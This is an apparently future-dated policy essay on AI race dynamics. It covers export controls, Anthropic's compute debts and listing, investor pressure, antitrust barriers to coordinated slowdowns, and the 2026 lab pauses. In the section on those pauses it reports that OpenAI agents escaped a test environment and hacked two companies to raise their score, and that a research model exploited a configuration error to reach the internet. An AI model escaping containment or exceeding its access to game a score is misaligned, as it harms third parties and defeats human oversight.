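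The controls may also have made Chinese labs tougher competitors on price. The analyst Grace Shao told Gordon that Chinese labs are careful with resources because they lack computing power, money and talent. Gordon adds that the shortage forced them to get more out of weaker chips. Cheap electricity and a willingness to accept thin profits also help keep prices low. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, which the consultant Paul Triolo said would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began.

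US labs released models more and more often while export controls were in force, but China stayed too close behind for this to show what the labs would do with a long lead.

Goldstein and Salib give a reason to doubt that US labs would use a lead to slow down. In their hypothetical ten-mile race, the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line would do best to call it off, but a runner half a mile from the finish, whose rival is still at the start, should keep running. If AI speeds up its own development, each step ahead is worth more than the last, so the leading country has more reason to invest as its lead grows. That matches the future Anthropic hopes for, in which America's lead is still growing in 2028.

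## Investor pressure and the expectation that one firm will win

Labs also hurry because they commit to paying for chips, power and data centres years before they know how much customers will spend, and then need revenue to grow fast enough to cover the bills.

### Bills that come before the revenue

By April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, and the total has grown since. They pay for much of it with profits from older businesses such as advertising and shopping, so they could survive if profits from AI came late.

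Anthropic, which has no older business to fund its AI work, listed its shares in November 2026, and its filings give an unusually full account of what a frontier lab has promised to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion. A year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the compute payments due in those 12 months. About $121 billion of the total commitments will go to Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude.

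Anthropic can't easily get out of these contracts. According to 凤凰网's *亏了800亿的Anthropic冲刺IPO，其最大对手却想学DeepSeek了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the part that covers computing power came to at least $518 billion over the next ten years. Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of that or must pay for it even if it doesn't use the capacity.

In June, Anthropic had signed customer contracts for about $10.8 billion of future work, roughly an eightieth of what it has since committed to pay. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

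Anthropic signs such contracts because waiting costs more. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab without enough capacity has to limit usage or turn new customers away for a while. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that if Anthropic books too little capacity, its customers go to competitors, and if it books too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth case that it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

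### What a lost year would cost

PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, estimated that Anthropic's revenue would have to reach between $345 billion and $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in spring 2026.

Using the lower figure, if revenue in the last quarter of 2026 merely matches the third, Anthropic would take in about $50 billion in 2026 and would have to grow by 62% a year to reach $345 billion. If growth stalled for a year and then resumed at the same rate, Anthropic would reach that revenue a year late, but its bills would stay the same.

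| | Revenue, 2027–2030 | Committed spending | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on schedule | $770 billion | about $450 billion | $320 billion |
| Growth one year late | $475 billion | about $450 billion | $25 billion |

The lost year costs $295 billion, and the $25 billion left would have to cover four years of salaries, taxes and any extra computing power. (The commitments include a few months of 2026, so the true remainder is slightly larger.)

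Anthropic would probably survive slowing down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing raised another $81 billion. But people who bought shares expecting $345 billion of revenue in 2030 would see only $213 billion.

Shorter delays cost much less. If every sale slipped by six weeks, the same calculation gives a loss of about $42 billion over the four years, or 5% of revenue. Even this estimate is probably too high, because a lab that delays its next model can keep selling its current ones.

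Anthropic owes these sums mostly to American companies, and it would owe the same amount if every Chinese lab closed.

### Whether one firm will take most of the market

The heads of larger companies have defended their spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for spare data centres. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

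Zuckerberg's comparison makes most sense if the market is winner-take-most, meaning the leading firm captures most of the profits. In such a market, a lab that arrives six months late may lose the whole prize, whereas it would lose roughly six months of sales if several labs could prosper. A bigger prize draws more spending in the contest model, so the belief that one firm will win can by itself speed up every lab.

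When one firm comes to dominate a market, the reason is usually network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Telephones and social networks work this way, but chatbots mostly don't. Claude doesn't become more useful to an accountant when her friends start using it. A lab does learn from its users, but its rivals also learn from theirs.

Switching costs can also lock customers in. A company that builds software on one lab's model can often change to another by editing a few lines of code, though it then has to retest everything. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which it would have less reason to do if customers already found it hard to leave. Personal agents may make switching harder, because someone whose agent manages their email and stores years of instructions will be reluctant to replace it.

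Market shares have moved a lot. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated how businesses divided their spending on access to language models.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| The three together | 69% | 88% |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these numbers, but Axios also reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business revenue by spring 2026. The early leader lost nearly half its share in two years, which is hard to reconcile with a market that one firm will win. However, the three leaders' combined share grew, and large firms have an advantage because training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand or a billion people use it. Cloud computing has similar economics, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have shared most of that market for years without one driving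 out the others.

Prices also suggest that no firm has won. OpenAI would not have cut the price of Luna by 80% if it had already won that part of the market. Even the company with the best model can charge a premium only until a competitor matches it.

This evidence counts against a winner-take-most market, but it doesn't imply that labs can slow down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because its models had slipped in practical quality relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue was still twelve times that of a year earlier. Customers who came that quickly can also leave quickly, so a lab in a market that hasn't tipped toward one firm has to keep releasing models to hold its position.

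The best remaining argument for a single winner is recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as achieving it, or "closing the loop", and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Rijo quotes an amendment in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. If the loop does close, market shares from 2023 to 2025 will be a poor guide to what follows. An executive who expects it to close will keep spending even if nothing in the current market suggests that one firm will win.

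### Which rivals investors watch

Investors mostly compare American labs with each other. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described a battle between the two start-ups in which the first to list would gain an advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. Fortune (2026) reported fierce competition for Anthropic's privately traded shares, while interest in OpenAI's had cooled. A fund manager choosing between the two will notice if one falls behind.

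Anthropic's listing documents do discuss China. They include about 94 pages of risk factors, the section where a company tells investors what could go wrong, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, picks out the parts that concern China:

- Tighter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster.
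- Third parties could distil Anthropic's models, sell the result for less and leave out the safety controls.
- Foreign governments could steal model weights.
- A conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years.
- Washington or Beijing could restrict whom Anthropic may serve.

Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so a listed risk may not worry anyone much, but the kinds of risk are still informative. Most of these would hurt Anthropic through copying, theft, supply or government action. Only the one about regulation concerns speed, and in it Anthropic makes the same argument to shareholders that companies make to Congress, against a law that would slow only Western labs.

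Investors who worry about Chinese labs tend to worry about prices. Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* reports that Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told clients that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was "almost equal to Anthropic" as a competitor for corporate customers at a quarter of the cost. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*, cites New Constructs, a research firm that doubts Anthropic has a viable business, partly because of open-source competition. Ma writes for the Global Times, which has an interest in praising Chinese models, but the concern is reasonable. Without the charge for donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue. An 8% price cut would have eliminated that profit if usage had not increased.

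The big companies have mostly justified their budgets to shareholders by pointing to customer demand they can't yet meet. But Zuckerberg raised national rivalry on Meta's earnings call in January 2025, the week of the DeepSeek scare, when he argued that the world's open-source standard for AI should be American.

### When Anthropic's shares rose

Investors' reaction to a delay at Anthropic suggests that they do not demand maximum speed. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the company's listing, Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, so a rise of that size would add more than $100 billion.

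The delay may not have caused the rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and investors could have taken them as a sign of how capable its models were. Amodei's essay also asked the government to regulate every frontier lab, which could protect a company already near the front. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how much they normally move. Only about 5% of the company was for sale in the listing, and modest orders can move a share price sharply when few shares are in circulation. If the shares typically moved by 5% a day, a move of 7% or more in either direction would happen by chance about one day in six.

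A careful study would subtract that morning's movement in other technology shares and then follow the price for several days, since opening price changes often fade. One company's shares on one day would still be weak evidence.

Investors also had good reasons to welcome the delay itself. According to the listing documents, a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, so a little more safety work protects shareholders too. Slowing down may also have been cheap. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, four times what it spent on serving customers. Six weeks of research at that rate costs about $2.2 billion, and a company renting extra capacity at high prices could sell some of that computing power to customers instead.

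So the rise is evidence against the claim that investors would punish any lab that slowed down alone, though it doesn't show that they like delays. Chinese labs were as close behind on Monday as on Friday, and shareholders didn't treat a six-week delay as an advantage for Moonshot or OpenAI. They might react differently to a year's delay, which would cost about seven times as much by the earlier arithmetic.

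Shareholders couldn't have blocked the delay anyway. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), the version of the prospectus from two days before the listing, a single special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission against shareholders' profits, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. Founders also control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. Investors can still make a slowdown expensive, because a lower share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff whose pay is partly in shares, but founders with most of the votes can choose to slow down despite this.

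### Financial pressure without China

If Chinese labs vanished, Anthropic would still owe $900.9 billion, and its customers could still leave for OpenAI or Google. Investors would still compare the American labs with one another, and executives who expect self-improvement to produce a single winner would still want their own lab to win. These pressures are larger than foreign competition, and they would last for years because the contracts do.

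Without foreign rivals, labs would face less pressure to keep prices low. Higher prices could tempt them to go faster, but would also help them pay their bills, which would make it easier to wait. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Government support might shrink too. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and promised faster permits for data centres. That October, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and warned that China was adding electricity supply much faster than America. Without China, labs would have to justify such requests by pointing to jobs and economic growth, which also persuade politicians but probably not as quickly. In the contest example, ending a subsidy worth a fifth of research costs slowed American firms far more than losing the Chinese rival did. The effect on real labs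 would take time, because they would still have to pay for the data centres they had already booked.

Removing China would also weaken the warning to shareholders that regulation helps competitors elsewhere. If a law then slowed every American lab equally, none would lose its place. The labs' debts would still affect which laws they could accept. A ban on selling new models for a year would push a lab like Anthropic towards the lower row of the table, and the lab would fight hard against it. A cap on research computing, like Parrack's, would still let the lab sell the rest of its capacity, and customers currently want more than it has.

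## What happened when labs tried to slow down in 2026

Anthropic's November delay was one of several attempts to slow down that people at US labs made or proposed in the second half of 2026. Chinese labs were only months behind throughout, so these attempts can show what stood in the way of slowing down while China was competing, but not what would happen without that competition.

| Date | Attempt | Obstacle that people named |
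|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Lab employees ask for tools to slow AI | Nobody has the tools, and governments must help build them |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | None |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes outside evaluators inside each lab | None |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes limits agreed among democracies' labs | Antitrust law and lack of government support |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes coordination with China | Foreign rivals, and the difficulty of checking on them |
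| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again | None |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord with no speed limit | Government policy, partly because of China |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model | None for a short delay, foreign rivals for a full pause |

### The letter and the first pause

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score. A week later, employees of the frontier labs published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government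 to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing it. They didn't ask their employers to slow down that summer, and the word "international" suggests they doubted that American rules would be enough.

OpenAI acted first, announcing on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold with no restart date. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that a coming model, Astra, might be a "Critical" hacking risk. Its own safety rules committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026).

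OpenAI paused for two weeks despite competition at home and from China. Days earlier, Anthropic, its closest American rival, had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month before, the Chinese lab Moonshot had come unexpectedly close with its release of Kimi K3.

It is harder to say how much the pause set OpenAI back. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of whatever it monitors. But Altman said the next model would still arrive soon and the pause would affect later ones, according to the Chinese news report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September.

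刘 also reports a suspicion that labs could blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference. Other commenters complained that nobody outside OpenAI could see evidence that the new safeguards were good enough, so outsiders had to rely on the company's own judgement. But the timing was bad for OpenAI's business. In the second quarter its revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were already disappointed that it was losing ground to Anthropic.

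### Amodei's three steps

By early September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement could be hard to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published a plan for pacing AI development, which the Chinese government attacked two days later. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

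His first step is to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside each lab with the same access as employees. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone. Constantin's (2026) *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* reports that Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

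The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei said parts of this were "legally challenging" and needed government support. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with China only in the third step, though he said the steps need not happen strictly in order.

At Davos in January, he argued that the labs could settle on a slower pace if they weren't competing with China. In September he proposed instead that the American labs reach an agreement among themselves first, while China was still competing.

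Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk posted "Dario is right". *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Hassabis also endorsed the call. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and warned against concentrating AI in a few hands, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By 14 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a joint standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

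The labs had agreed on the least demanding step. An evaluator can report that a lab is breaking its promises, but a lab still has to promise to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the labs could in theory slow down at any time, but list domestic competition, global competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to doing so together.

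### A second pause and a White House accord

On 25 September OpenAI suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, again with no restart date, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), a French report. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October. The pause lasted about four weeks at most, and OpenAI may have resumed some of the work sooner.

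Le Recul notes that four days after the suspension, OpenAI released a new model that the company rated "Critical" for hacking. This was consistent with OpenAI's announcement because it had already trained the model, but customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

That same day, 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The document refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution.

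The Accord adopted Amodei's evaluators but not his limits on speed, the combination that does little to reduce the danger in Gan's model. Foreign competition seems to be part of the reason the Accord left out the limits. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, attributes Trump's resistance to limits to a fear of weakening America's position against China. But on the day of the signing Trump also vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution, so he might oppose speed limits even if America had no rival.

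Altman also said that day that OpenAI would delay listing its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", which removed one source of pressure. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would add pressure.

### Anthropic delays its next model

In his second essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because of authoritarian states, but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely.

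Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Investors bid up its shares, whereas a fall in the price might have deterred other labs from slowing down.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman suggest a starting point for shared safety standards and want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They think commercial competition helps progress and protects against concentrated power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the best systems. Amodei blames commercial competition for part of the danger, so the two companies disagree about whether domestic rivalry is a problem.

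Amazon released its Ergo model a day later, but Ergo is below the frontier and Amazon must have scheduled it earlier. Rivals had no time to respond to Anthropic's delay in the first week of December. Their training decisions in January will be better evidence of how they respond.

### Why an agreement between labs may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. If three labs develop a common test for hacking skills, that is probably legal. If they agree that none of them will start a large training run before March, they are holding back a better product, which may be illegal even if their intentions are good. A lab that delays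 alone has made no agreement, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each pause without seeking approval.

Amodei therefore wants a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss pacing. He says governments only need to permit the talks, not take part in them. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July to create an exemption for labs that share information about threats. The labs would probably need a broader exemption to agree to limit their pace.

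For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow down deserve special protection. Most opposed an exemption written by Congress but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as the Justice Department's business review letters, which tell companies in advance whether the department would challenge their plans. One expert thought that a standards organisation could work within existing law, which is the route OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to be taking. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competitors.

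The experts also disagreed about whether courts could accept safety as a justification. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. A lab that told a judge that competition makes it rush would be making much the same argument.

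In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But a US exemption would not cover all the companies' markets. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin finds that the only informal protection it offers for standards agreed among competitors is for sustainability standards.

None of this depends on China, and the absence of Chinese competition could make the legal problem worse. While Chinese labs compete, American labs that agreed to slow down would risk losing customers to them, which limits how much they could use the agreement to raise prices. Without Chinese labs, the agreement would cover nearly everyone at or near the frontier, so a judge applying the rule of reason would have more cause to see it as a cartel.

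A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same statute aren't conspiring, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution, arguing that developers have already shown their incentives don't lead them to keep AI safe. Removing China as a rival would then help, since the rivalry's main effect in Washington is to make such laws harder to pass.

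### Promises that depend on rivals

The labs' own safety policies contain a related weakness. Like OpenAI, other labs have clauses that let them relax their requirements if a rival is careless. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's policy at that time let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, and it promised to press the US government to regulate if this happened.

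All three companies wrote these clauses about other developers in general, not just foreign ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now commits to delay only if it thinks it is ahead. A lab behind an American competitor would not meet that condition, whether or not it also had Chinese rivals.

Labs may use such clauses but don't have to. In August OpenAI applied the stricter part of its rules and paused, although Anthropic had not. OpenAI also said it would revise those rules, so the clause may change. In principles published in April, OpenAI had predicted periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further.

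### Delays of weeks and delays of years

These delays were too short to show that OpenAI and Anthropic don't care about Chinese competition. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of the lead and a two-week pause about a fifteenth. Neither was long enough for a Chinese lab to overtake them.

Six weeks is a long time compared with the gaps between American labs, though, and a lab can lose first place in that time. These short delays test how labs respond to domestic competition more than to foreign competition, and the labs passed only in part. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked other companies, which is a stronger motive than most labs will ever have, and it still kept releasing models. Anthropic's delay is more impressive because no comparable disaster there forced it, but it has only just begun. Neither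 company has yet shown that it would accept losing its place for long.

The other objection is that Chinese labs would gain from longer delays. In May, Anthropic described America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei's September essay is harder to reconcile with that aim than his six-week delay, because he thinks greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two. If Chinese labs kept up their present speed, a year's delay would turn a seven-month American lead into a five-month deficit.

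That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese labs would also slow down once they had less to copy. In Gan's model of a foreign follower, this slowdown doubles the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped completely, and pacing would not stop the leader completely. Amodei relies on export controls to keep Chinese labs short of chips, and he wants governments to seek an agreement with China while the controls stay in place.

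In October, shortly after OpenAI's two pauses, the Chinese lab Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored above Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. The pauses probably don't explain this result, because Astra was already on sale before the second one and Altman had said that the first would mainly affect later models. If the pauses helped Chinese labs, the effect should appear when their models are compared with those OpenAI releases in 2027.

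Competition from China, then, discourages a year-long delay much more than a six-week one. But an American lab that delayed for a year on its own would fall behind other American labs long before a Chinese lab caught up. Labs could therefore delay that long only through an agreement or a law.
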